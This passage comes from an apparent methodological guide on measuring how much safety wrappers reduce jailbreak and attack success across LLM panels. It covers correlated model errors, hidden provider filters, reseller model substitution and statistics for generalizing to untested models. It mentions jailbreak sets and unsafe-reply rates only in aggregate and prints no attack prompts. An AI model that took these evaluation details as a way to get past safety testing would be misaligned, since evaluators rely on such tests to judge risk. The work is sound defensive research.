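| ASR after one shared correction | 29.4% | 17.2% | 12.3 points |

The shared correction uses the average error rates, 6% and 12.5%, for both conditions. Instead of removing the false gain, it makes it larger.

Sharing a correction between models carries the same danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on accuracy in university-level biology questions. The value of 1 − α − β, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A shared correction reversed the two models' ranking, with apparently high confidence. A judge that scores as low as 0.09 needs to be replaced rather than corrected, because dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in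 the estimate.

Correcting an automatic judge's scores separately for each prompt takes many labelled replies. In one of Crayton's comparisons, the judge measured a difference of 11.3 points, and a correction based on 48 labelled replies per prompt reduced this to 3.2. The uncertainty interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so the corrected figure was too uncertain to be useful. When the reference rater scored the replies to 300 matched cases directly, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The equivalent for a safety wrapper is to have people label replies to the same requests with and without the wrapper, then report the difference between the two sets of labels.

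## Which models should be tested, and what do closed models hide?

Results for six models describe only those six, even if the scoring is perfect. A claim about other models treats the six as a sample, so how well the results support it depends on which models it covers and how the tester chose the six.

### What a panel can stand for

A buyer comparing suppliers cares about the models on sale today. A hospital that runs everything on its own hardware may care only about open models below a certain size. A company that expects to switch models every few months cares about future models, which nobody can test yet.

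Most studies test whichever models are convenient. Khan and colleagues began with the only two models that were available through a GitHub Copilot subscription and answered a test message. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead chose 12 models to cover different families and release periods, and ran them as agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios.

An old model is a poor stand-in for its successor. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash behaved unsafely in more than 70% of runs and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in far fewer, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved on DeepSeek-V3.2 but stayed in the middle of the range. Jia and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of the versions they tested.

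### Why ten models may not be ten independent trials

Developers train on much of the same web text and build new releases on old ones. Some also use *distillation*, training one model on another's output. Models with different names can therefore behave very similarly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

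| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Having the same developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on HELM, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, so a panel with both would practically count one model twice. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

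Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for this. In its simplest form,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 91% instead, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full version of κ also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

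Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy across 130 models. They compared only models from different developers to rule out distillation within a company as the explanation, but the trend could still come from one company training its models on another's output.

Choosing models from different families may not make a panel much more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

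These studies measured errors on questions with right answers, not the effects of safety wrappers. If models also tend to fail on the same attacks, running ten models on 100 attacks gives much less information than 1,000 independent trials. An unrepresentative set of attacks would distort the results on all ten models in the same direction, so adding an eleventh model wouldn't correct the distortion.

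Similarity in the wrapper's effects is a separate problem. Suppose a panel has k models in families of m models each, and the effects on two models from the same family have correlation ρ. For estimating the average effect, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent models. Here are the values for ten models with an invented ρ of 0.6:

| Panel of ten | Equivalent independent models |
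|---|---|
| Ten families, one model each | 10 |
| Five families, two models each | 6.3 |
| Two families, five models each | 2.9 |

Estimating the real ρ would take several models from each of several families. Gringras tested one model per company, so those results can't provide an estimate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to model judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above about 2.6. Adding similar base models to a wrapper test also has diminishing returns, though these figures apply only to judges.

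Similarity among the tested models is a problem when they resemble each other more than they resemble the models the claim covers. If a wrapper had the same effect on every model, testing one would be enough.

### How to spread the panel

One model from each of six developers is usually more informative than six models from one developer. The effects of size and reasoning, however, are easier to study within a model family. A small and a large version of the same model probably had similar training, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. Many models can also run with reasoning on or off. Testing both settings shows the effect of reasoning alone, although the pair still counts as one model.

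If models are run with different settings, the effects of those settings can be mistaken for differences between the models. In the six-model Enmo test, for example, Khan and colleagues ran Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3 Flash with different thinking settings.

The panel should also cover a range of bare safety, because less safe models have more headroom. The same Enmo test shows how much this matters:

| Models included | Average change in unsafe rate |
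|---|---|
| The two least safe | −6.2 points |
| All six | −2.8 points |
| The four safest | −1.1 points |

A paper that had tested only the two least safe models would have reported more than twice the average gain. To avoid this, a tester can run candidate models without the wrapper, group them by low, middle and high ASR, and choose some from each group. The tester needs a separate set of attacks for this step, so that noise in the scores without the wrapper doesn't create false gains in the main test.

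Jia and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed a few sentences of an agent's prompt. Most models had a lower ASR when the prompt warned of safety risks and prohibited out-of-scope actions than when it described the agent as trusted to operate independently. Several of the less safe models improved substantially, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little room to improve because their ASRs were already below 10%. No condition omitted both texts, so part of the difference may come from the trusting prompt making agents less careful.

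Testing models spread evenly across safety levels shows how the wrapper's effect varies, but a plain average of the results doesn't estimate its effect across the market. If four fifths of a company's traffic goes to models like the four safest in the Enmo test and one fifth to models like the other two, the expected change is 0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × (−6.2), or about −2.1 points.

### Which models to hold out

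A model can influence a wrapper without running inside it. In the first round of Enmo tuning, GPT-5.3-Codex read the failures, proposed the edits and wrote harder attacks, though it was never the base model. It was therefore not completely new to the wrapper when Khan and colleagues tested it as a base model. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, and calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model. Testers should list every model that wrote, judged or debugged any part of the system.

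Because related models may behave alike, holding out a single model is a weak test if its siblings stay in development. A stricter test holds out whole families:

1. Group the models by developer and known ancestry. Merge groups whose replies are nearly identical, using a measure such as behavioural distance.
2. Set one family aside and tune the wrapper on the others.
3. Freeze the wrapper and test it on the family that was set aside.
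4. Start again from the untuned wrapper with a different family set aside, until each has had a turn.

This works well when a program does the tuning. Each round produces a slightly different wrapper, so the results describe the tuning method rather than any single wrapper. People who tune by hand can't forget what they learned in earlier rounds, so they should set aside one or two model families at the start and not use them until the end.

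One of the held-out models in the six-model Enmo test, Claude Haiku 5.5, belongs to the same family as the development model. Without it, the average change is −3.2 points instead of −2.7, so the family relationship doesn't explain the gain in that test.

The best evidence about future models comes from models released after the wrapper was frozen, since nobody could have tuned the wrapper on them. A dated, unalterable copy of the wrapper lets outsiders check that it came first. A small gain on a new model is still hard to interpret, because the model's developer may have trained it on the same published attacks, leaving fewer for the wrapper to stop.

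### Hidden prompts, filters and settings

Programs usually reach a closed model through an *API*, a connection that takes requests and returns replies. The provider can run other software between the API and the model, so a tester's "bare" model may already have a wrapper.

*API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose the amount of randomness, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. If a hidden system prompt already contains safety instructions, an added safety prompt could look useless, even though it might work well on the same model served without the hidden one.

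Providers also block some requests before the model sees them. In the first round of Enmo testing, the platform's filter blocked 21 of 150 requests to GPT-5.3-Codex without the wrapper and 19 with each of two versions of the wrapper. These were all 59 blocks in that round, so the filter blocked nothing sent to Haiku. Khan and colleagues counted the blocks as refusals and reported them separately.

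Counting blocks as refusals makes sense for a buyer who will use the same platform, because users get no harmful reply either way. But the result then reflects both the platform and the model. Suppose a wrapper cuts a model's ASR from 40% to 20%, and a provider's filter blocks 60% of attacks, whether or not they would have worked. The measured ASR falls from 16% to 8%. The wrapper still halves the ASR, but the absolute reduction is 8 points instead of 20. Compared with an unfiltered open model, the closed model would seem to benefit less, even if both models responded to the wrapper identically.

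The wrapper itself can also trigger filters, so one that contains examples of attacks might get a harmless request blocked. The tester should record blocks, refusals and answers separately, with and without the wrapper, for both harmful and harmless requests. Separating these outcomes is harder when models come through different services. Hadeliya and colleagues reached GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI and their other three models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and could not fully separate providers' filters from the models' own behaviour.

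A model may also refuse the wrapper's instructions or be unable to follow them. While trying another scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, Gringras put a benchmark's restrictive instructions into the scaffold's system prompt. The scaffold then failed on GPT-5.2 in all ten cases tested. The cause was a conflict between two sets of instructions, not a refusal, but either would look like an ineffective wrapper in a results table. Logging every intermediate call shows whether the wrapper ran.

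Testers can't control every setting. Gringras set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero on five models, but GPT-5.2 doesn't allow this. Leaving out GPT-5.2 changed the average effect of map-reduce only from −7.3 to −7.4 points, so the setting made little difference to that result.

Limits on reply length caused more trouble. Gringras reached Gemini 3 Pro through two Google services and through OpenRouter, where calls had a limit of 1,024 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, 3.0% of replies from OpenRouter had no readable answer, compared with 0.6% from each Google service. ReAct replies were unreadable more often than direct ones, so ReAct seemed to lower Gemini's score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out.

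### Is it the right model?

The reply may also come from a different model than the one the tester requested. In Gringras's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras excluded all 2,000 records and has no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro. The study also dropped 66 GPT-5.2 records in which the stored prompt belonged to another question.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the general problem as a provider serving a different model from the one it advertises, intentionally or not. The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such resellers, which 187 research papers had used, and audited 24 endpoints (each a specific model sold by a specific reseller) from three of them.

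Their main tool sends specially written questions and finds the known model whose replies are closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged correctly labeled endpoints 3% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the eleven. A match is only evidence of which model is running, and Zhang and colleagues don't treat it as proof.

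Ordinary benchmarks can fail to reveal that a provider has substituted one model for another. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini behaved like the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The real GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on a set of difficult science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), but differed more on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%).

Safety results changed too. Under one jailbreak, the official Gemini-2.5-Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 out of 1, while all three resellers' versions scored about 0.67. If a tester ran the bare model through the official API and the wrapped one through a reseller, a wrapper that did nothing would appear to lower the harmfulness score by about a quarter.

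Some substitutions affect only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* runs the advertised model locally and measures how improbable each API reply would be under that model. It adjusts for differences in randomness across the whole batch, then counts the replies that remain very improbable. With 200 requests, it detected substitution in 10% of requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 endpoints with no substitution no more than 7% of the time. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it missed the substitution completely.

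This method needs the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it to check GPT or Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking closed services through the reasoning summaries they show users.

### Changes during the test

A correctly named model can still change from one week to the next. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour they sent the letter "x" and requested a single token with its *log probabilities*, which show how likely each candidate token was. These numbers vary a little between identical requests because servers process many users' requests together and on different hardware, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

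They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a month-long test of ten endpoints would have about an even chance of at least one change. The rate varied widely by provider, and none of the suspected changes were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also works only where the API returns log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

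If a tester runs the bare model in March and the wrapped one in May, a change to the model in April will look like an effect of the wrapper. Sending bare and wrapped requests in random order over the same period prevents most of this. Repeating a fixed set of bare requests at the start and end helps reveal any change.

### What open weights allow

A tester who runs a model from downloaded weights can fix the system prompt, temperature, numerical precision and software version. If suitable software processes one request at a time, repeated calculations can match exactly, as the scores in *API-TAIL* did. The tester can also keep using the model after its developer stops offering it.

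Open weights also let testers read the model's probabilities. A safety prompt might raise the probability of a refusal from 10% to 40% without changing the most likely reply, and a tester who sees only that reply will miss the shift.

These advantages disappear when someone else hosts the model. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. *API-TAIL* excluded ten hosted endpoints for two open models because they used heavily compressed weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. *Token Arena* (2026) found that accuracy differed among 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B. A results table should therefore state who ran each model and whether its weights are open.

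Testers often compare a wrapper's average effect on open and closed models, but the two groups usually also differ in size, developer and safety training. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the open Llama-3.3-70B had the highest attack success rate, at more than 80%, but the closed Doubao-Seed-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Flash were also above 70%. The open GLM-5.1 was safer than several closed models and second only to the Claude models.

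A tester can isolate the effect of the provider's software by running one open model both locally and through a commercial API, with and without the wrapper. The weights are the same if the API serves the advertised model uncompressed. If the wrapper lowers ASR by 12 points locally and 5 through the API, the 7-point difference comes from the provider's prompts, filters and settings, or from chance.

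## What statistics support a claim about models that were not tested?

A wrapper's measured effect depends partly on which requests and models were tested. Most papers report a margin of error for the choice of requests but not for the choice of models. That is enough to support a claim about one model.

### The same items with and without the wrapper

When a tester runs the same items on one model with and without the wrapper, most items get the same result both times. Only the items whose results change give information about the wrapper. If the wrapper fixes b of the n items (unsafe without it, safe with it) and breaks c (safe without it, unsafe with it), the unsafe rate changes by (c − b)/n.

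*McNemar's test* compares b with c. If the wrapper had no effect, a changed item would be as likely to be fixed as broken, so the changes would behave like b + c fair coin tosses. In the third round of Enmo tests, Khan and colleagues found the wrapper fixed 10 items on GPT-5.3-Codex and broke 3. Thirteen fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 9% of the time, so p = 0.09.

In a larger, medical example, Afrasyab (2026), *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, gave four closed models 300 clinical items each. The wrapper was a prompt that told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if too much was missing. Across the 1,200 pairs of answers with and without the wrapper, 348 answers stopped being overconfident and 52 became overconfident. The overconfidence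 rate therefore fell by 296/1,200, or 24.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21.8 to 27.7. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples would have widened the margin of error from about 3.0 points to 3.7.

However, a margin of error does not account for bias in the judge. The same reduction was 13.1 points when measured with a second judge. The wrapper also cut correct diagnoses on cases with complete information from 80.3% to 50.3%.

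The p-value also depends on what counts as a fixed item. In the six-model Enmo test, unsafe replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 9 to 2, so the wrapper fixed at most 9 attack items and broke at most 2. That gives a p-value of at most 0.065. Khan and colleagues report 0.21, so their p-values must include changes other than those in unsafe replies, most likely refusals of harmless requests.

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but test sets often contain closely related items. The 290 items in Enmo's third round included 40 jailbreaks made from only eight harmful goals, each disguised in five ways. The formula for related models applies here too. If results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 jailbreaks are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent items. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*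 (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which ignoring groups of related questions made the standard error of a model's score too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on how large and how closely related the groups were.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups:

1. Draw goals at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep every version of each drawn goal, with its bare and wrapped results.
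3. Recalculate the effect.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

### Why thousands of items can still be a sample of six

Gringras used this kind of resampling on more than 60,000 responses to put a 95% interval, from −8.1 to −6.4, around map-reduce's average effect of −7.3 points. Each resample changed the test questions but kept the same six models, so the interval shows how much the result might change with other questions, not with other models.

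The six models' changes ranged from −15.5 to +0.9 points. Treating those six numbers as the sample gives a mean of −7.0 and an interval from −14.6 to +0.6. That interval is about nine times as wide and includes zero, and adding more questions would barely narrow it.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake in language research the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell his example in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. A researcher picks a few nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. A second researcher picks other words and finds the opposite. Both results would replicate with new participants and the same words, because each researcher's nouns and verbs really did differ in difficulty. Neither result supports a claim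 about nouns and verbs in general, and testing more people would only make each researcher more confident.

In a test of a wrapper, the models correspond to the words and the attacks to the people. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of Clark's type and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation could give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. *The generalizability crisis* extends the argument to tasks and research sites, which psychologists also generalise over without treating them as samples.

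Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many times "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, 500 times per condition. It was right 48.2% of the time with one wording of the question and 76.2% with another. When they replaced the words "mango" and "peach" in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right 29.6% of the time. The usual margin of error on each figure is about four points, but it applies only to the question wording and list words used in that condition. The experiment varied the prompt on a single model, so it supports the general warning about extending results to untested conditions but doesn't measure how much models differ.

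Treating models as fixed is appropriate when the claim is only about the models tested. A company choosing between GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 wants to know about those two models, so an interval based on items is the right one. The fallacy is using that same interval to support a claim about language models in general.

### A model of effects that vary

Statisticians handle both sources of variation with a *mixed model*. For base model m and item i, let w be 0 without the wrapper and 1 with it:

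y_imw = μ + a_i + u_m + (β + b_m) × w + ε_imw

- μ is the average bare score.
- a_i is how much easier or harder item i is than average.
- u_m is how far model m's bare score lies from average.
- β is the wrapper's average effect.
- b_m is how far the effect on model m lies from β.
- ε_imw is the remaining noise.

(Each response is either safe or unsafe, so analysts usually apply the formula to log-odds.)

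If b_m is a *random effect*, the analyst assumes that the b_m values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Then β is the average effect over all the models the panel represents, and τ measures how much the effect differs between them. If b_m is a *fixed effect*, the analyst estimates a separate value for each tested model without assuming a distribution for them, so the estimates for six models give no basis for predicting a seventh. Mandujano Reyes treats models as fixed and questions as random, which suits that paper's comparison of six named models.

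With k models, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√((τ² + s²) / k)

where s is the noise in one model's measured effect. Testing more items reduces s but not τ. Suppose τ is 2.5 points and s is 1.8 points with 225 attacks per model. With six models, the standard error is 1.26 points. Using a hundred times as many attacks only brings it down to 1.02.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for agent leaderboards in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* and estimate its size. Most of the benchmarks they analysed had only two or three scaffolds. Because the uncertainty came from having so few scaffolds, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of each benchmark's model ranking by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is about task success rather than safety.

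*From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) reports results across languages, which take the place of models here. One model's question-answering scores had a standard deviation of 8.9 points between languages. Within a language, the standard deviation from resampling the questions and rerunning the model averaged 0.9 points.

A mixed model can easily omit the important term, which is the variation in the condition's effect between language models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) re-analyses an experiment on six language models as if they were a sample from a larger population, but it lets only their starting levels, u_m, vary. This assumes that the experimental condition changes all of them equally, so the standard error for that effect doesn't cover new models that respond differently.

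Adding the missing term may not work either. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two versions of its analysis in which the effects varied by model. Both gave *singular fits*, meaning that the software estimated some source of variation as exactly zero or could not separate it from another. Singular fits are common when few models are tested, and they don't show that the effects are equal across models. The study reports a simpler version instead.

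### The next model after six

With one measured effect per model, a simple calculation gives nearly the same answer as a mixed-effects model. In the six-model Enmo test, the unsafe rate changed by −3.1, −0.9, −5.8, −1.3, +0.9 and −6.6 points.

1. **Mean.** The six changes add up to −16.8, so the mean is −2.8 points.
2. **Standard deviation.** The squared distances from the mean add up to 43.1. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives 2.9.
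3. **Interval for the mean.** The standard error is 2.9/√6, or 1.2. With six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The margin is 3.1 points, so the interval runs from about −5.9 to +0.3.
4. **Prediction interval.** The change on one further model differs from the estimated mean for two reasons: the mean is uncertain, and the new model has its own effect. The margin is 2.57 × 2.9 × √(1 + 1/6), or about 8.2 points. The interval runs from about −11.0 to +5.4.

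The wrapper therefore probably reduces the unsafe rate on average, though zero is just inside the interval. For any one new model, the data are compatible with either a large reduction or a clear increase. Under the same assumptions, the measured unsafe rate for that model has about a one in five chance of going up.

More models would settle the average but not the next model's result. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the margins would be:

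| Models tested | Margin for the mean | Margin for one further model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±7.3 | ±14.6 |
| 6 | ±3.1 | ±8.2 |
| 12 | ±1.9 | ±6.7 |
| 24 | ±1.2 | ±6.2 |
| No limit | 0 | ±5.8 |

With 12 models, the interval for the mean would exclude zero. The prediction interval would still include zero no matter how many models the tester added, because a wrapper whose effects vary this much would make some models worse.

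Part of the spread is noise, however. The counts of unsafe replies limit how much. Depending on how many attacks succeeded both with and without the wrapper, noise accounts for somewhere between 15% and 55% of the variance between the six changes. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the standard formula for predicting the true effect in a new case, without the noise in measuring it:

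mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the mean, and t has k − 2 degrees of freedom, one fewer than in the calculation above, to allow for the uncertainty in τ. The interval is −9.2 to +3.6 if noise accounts for 55% of the variance, and again −11.0 to +5.4 if it accounts for 15%. Both intervals include zero, so removing the noise doesn't rule out harm on the next model.

The calculation also assumes that the six models are a random sample of the models the claim covers, but they were not chosen at random. Two are Claude models, so the six may provide less evidence than six independent models would. One of those two, Haiku 4.5, was also the development model. Without it, the prediction interval runs from −12.7 to +7.2.

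The calculation also assumes that effects are roughly normally distributed. Effects in percentage points can't be exactly normal, since a model with an unsafe rate of 4% can't improve by 11 points. Measuring effects in log-odds would avoid this limit. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines coverage as an average over many repetitions of the method, so a 95% interval from one particular set of six models may cover more or less than 95% of future models.

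### Estimating the spread from a few models

The standard deviation is the least certain number in the calculation. If the effects are normally distributed, six values with a standard deviation of 2.9 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.8 to 7.2. Most models would benefit from the wrapper if the true value is 1.8, but about a third would do worse with it if the true value is 7.2.

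Bayesian methods help somewhat. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that states which values of τ are plausible before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. A common choice is a half-normal prior, which makes larger values increasingly unlikely. With a scale of 3 points, for example, it gives a 5% chance that τ is above 6 points. The prior makes it less likely that one odd model will push the estimate to an extreme. The Bayesian prediction also accounts for uncertainty about τ, whereas the simple formula uses a single estimate. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* calls the Bayesian approach the more natural framework for such predictions.

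Studies of language models already use these methods. Hardy and colleagues used priors that discourage extreme values because sparse leaderboards can give unstable estimates. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) puts half-normal priors on the sources of variation in the accuracy of seven models across 63 languages.

The same calculation improves the estimates for individual models by *borrowing strength*, as *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes. It pulls each measured effect towards the mean, and pulls noisier ones further:

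estimate = mean + (τ² / (τ² + s²)) × (measured effect − mean)

GLM-5.3 Flash's unsafe rate rose by 0.9 points with the Enmo wrapper. If τ is 2.2 and the noise s is 2.0, the fraction is 0.55, and the estimated change is −2.8 + 0.55 × 3.7, or about −0.8 points. The wrapper therefore most likely has a small benefit for this model, and noise made it look harmful.

With six models, though, the answer still depends a good deal on the prior, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with a wider and a narrower prior and report whether the conclusion changes. The choice of prior cannot correct for a panel that doesn't represent the untested models.

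### Claims that the wrapper helps every model, or some of them

The claim that a wrapper helps every model on the panel covers only tested models, so it doesn't require predicting results for other models. The right test for it is the *intersection-union test*, which tests each model separately at the 5% level and accepts the claim only if every test passes, meaning that even the largest p-value is below 0.05.

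A claim that the wrapper helps every tested model needs no correction for multiple tests if each model must pass its own test at the 5% level. Suppose the claim is false because the wrapper doesn't help model D. The tester will make the false claim only if model D passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, requiring every model to pass makes it easier to miss real effects. If the wrapper helps all six models and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all six will pass only about 26% of the time, assuming the tests are independent.

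Enmo's wrapper did not help every tested model, because the unsafe rate rose on GLM-5.3 Flash. Afrasyab's wrapper reduced the unsafe rate on all four models tested, and even the weakest result, for Grok 4.3, had a p-value of 0.007. However, the reductions were 43.0, 30.0, 19.3 and 6.3 percentage points, so the prediction interval for a fifth model runs from a reduction of 80 points to an increase of 31. Strong evidence that a wrapper helps every tested model can therefore provide almost no evidence that it will help an untested one.

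A weaker claim is that the wrapper helps at least u of the n models. Authors often support it by counting the significant results. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, explain why that fails, using datasets where this section has models. With 100 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. They recommend a *partial conjunction test* instead. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, describe the basic method, which ignores the u − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. The simplest version works like this:

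1. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Take the one in position u.
3. Multiply it by n − u + 1.
4. Accept the claim if the result is 0.05 or less, and if the same holds for every smaller u.

This version remains valid when the tests are related, as they are when every model faces the same attacks.

In the six-model Enmo test, Gemma's unsafe replies fell from 23 to 8. Whichever attacks produced those replies, the p-value for a reduction is at most 0.0053. Multiplying by 6 gives 0.032, which supports the claim that the wrapper helped at least one of the six models. For the claim that it helped at least two, multiplying the second-smallest worst-case p-value, about 0.033 for Haiku 4.5, by 5 gives 0.16, so the totals alone don't establish that claim. A tester with the item-by-item results could calculate the exact p-values and might be able to claim more.

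### Naming the models that benefited

A tester who wants to name the models that the wrapper helped needs to correct for multiple tests, because each extra model is another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19.2% of the simulations. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, this fell to 4.2%. On real accuracy data from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

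*Holm's method* protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. All four of Afrasyab's models pass. Khan and colleagues report two significant p-values for the full wrapper, 0.035 and 0.036. Neither would pass with six models, because the first threshold is 0.0083.

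The tester should also choose the main comparison in advance. If the tester tries several wrapper versions, judges and benchmarks but corrects only for the number of models, most of the multiple-comparisons problem remains.

### Claims that the wrapper helps all models equally

With small samples, a non-significant interaction test does not show that the wrapper works equally well on every model, though authors sometimes conclude that it does. In the Enmo test, the changes on Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3 Flash were −3.1 and +0.9 points. The 4-point difference is not significant, but its 90% interval runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the wrapper may work equally well on both models or much better on one of them.

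An *equivalence test* assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference below the negative margin and one above the positive margin. If both do so at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins.

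Gringras chose an equivalence margin of ±2 points before collecting data. The 90% interval for ReAct's average effect was −1.19 to −0.30, which is within that margin, so ReAct was equivalent to a direct call on average. It was also statistically significantly worse, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. Both results can hold because, with this many responses, a test can detect an effect too small to matter.

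However, that test compares the average effect with zero. It doesn't compare the models with each other, and Gringras's interaction test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the scaffolds affected all models alike. To claim equal effects, a tester has to run the equivalence test on the difference in effect between each pair of models, or 15 pairs for a panel of six. Because every pair must pass, this is an intersection-union test and needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

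Showing that a wrapper's effects on two models differ by less than 2 points takes far more data than most studies have. With 225 attacks per model, the standard error of each model's change is about 2 points, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.8. The 90% interval then extends 4.7 points either way and can't fit inside the 2-point margin even if the effects are identical. A study would need nearly 4,000 attacks per model to have an 80% chance of passing for just one pair of models with equal effects.

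The margin also has to suit the risk. A 2-point margin is small on Gringras's safety scores, but on a model with a 4% unsafe rate it would allow 50% more harmful replies.

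## How can a full test be put together?

A hypothetical wrapper can show how the controls, the panel and the statistics fit together. Its first part is a safety prompt of about 600 tokens, which goes before each request. The base model drafts an answer, and the second part, a critic, reviews the draft. The critic is the same model with different instructions. If it flags a problem, the model revises the answer once, so each request takes two or three model calls.

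The critic that Gringras tested works in much the same way. It raised some models' safety scores and lowered others', so the builders can't assume that theirs will help every model.

### The claim and the models it covers

The builders first write down the claim that the wrapper lowers the share of attacks that get a harmful reply and raises refusals of harmless requests by no more than 3 percentage points. They also define the models the claim covers, for example general-purpose chat models that accept a system prompt, come from one of eight named developers and cost less than a stated price per token. An outsider should be able to tell from the definition whether any new release qualifies.

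The builders tune the wrapper on three models and hold out six from other families. The six differ in how safe they are without the wrapper. Four of them are already available, and the other two will be the first to meet the definition of an eligible model after the builders publish their plan.

### Tuning every method equally

Suppose the builders try 20 versions of the wrapper on the development models, using 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests, and keep the best. That version will probably beat an untuned baseline even if its design is no better, because the builders refined it and the best of 20 scores is partly due to luck. They should therefore put the same effort into the baselines, trying 20 wordings of a one-sentence reminder and 20 rules for combining repeated samples, with the same models, items and selection rule. They should leave the placebo prompts untuned, since picking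 the ones that lower ASR would defeat the placebos' purpose.

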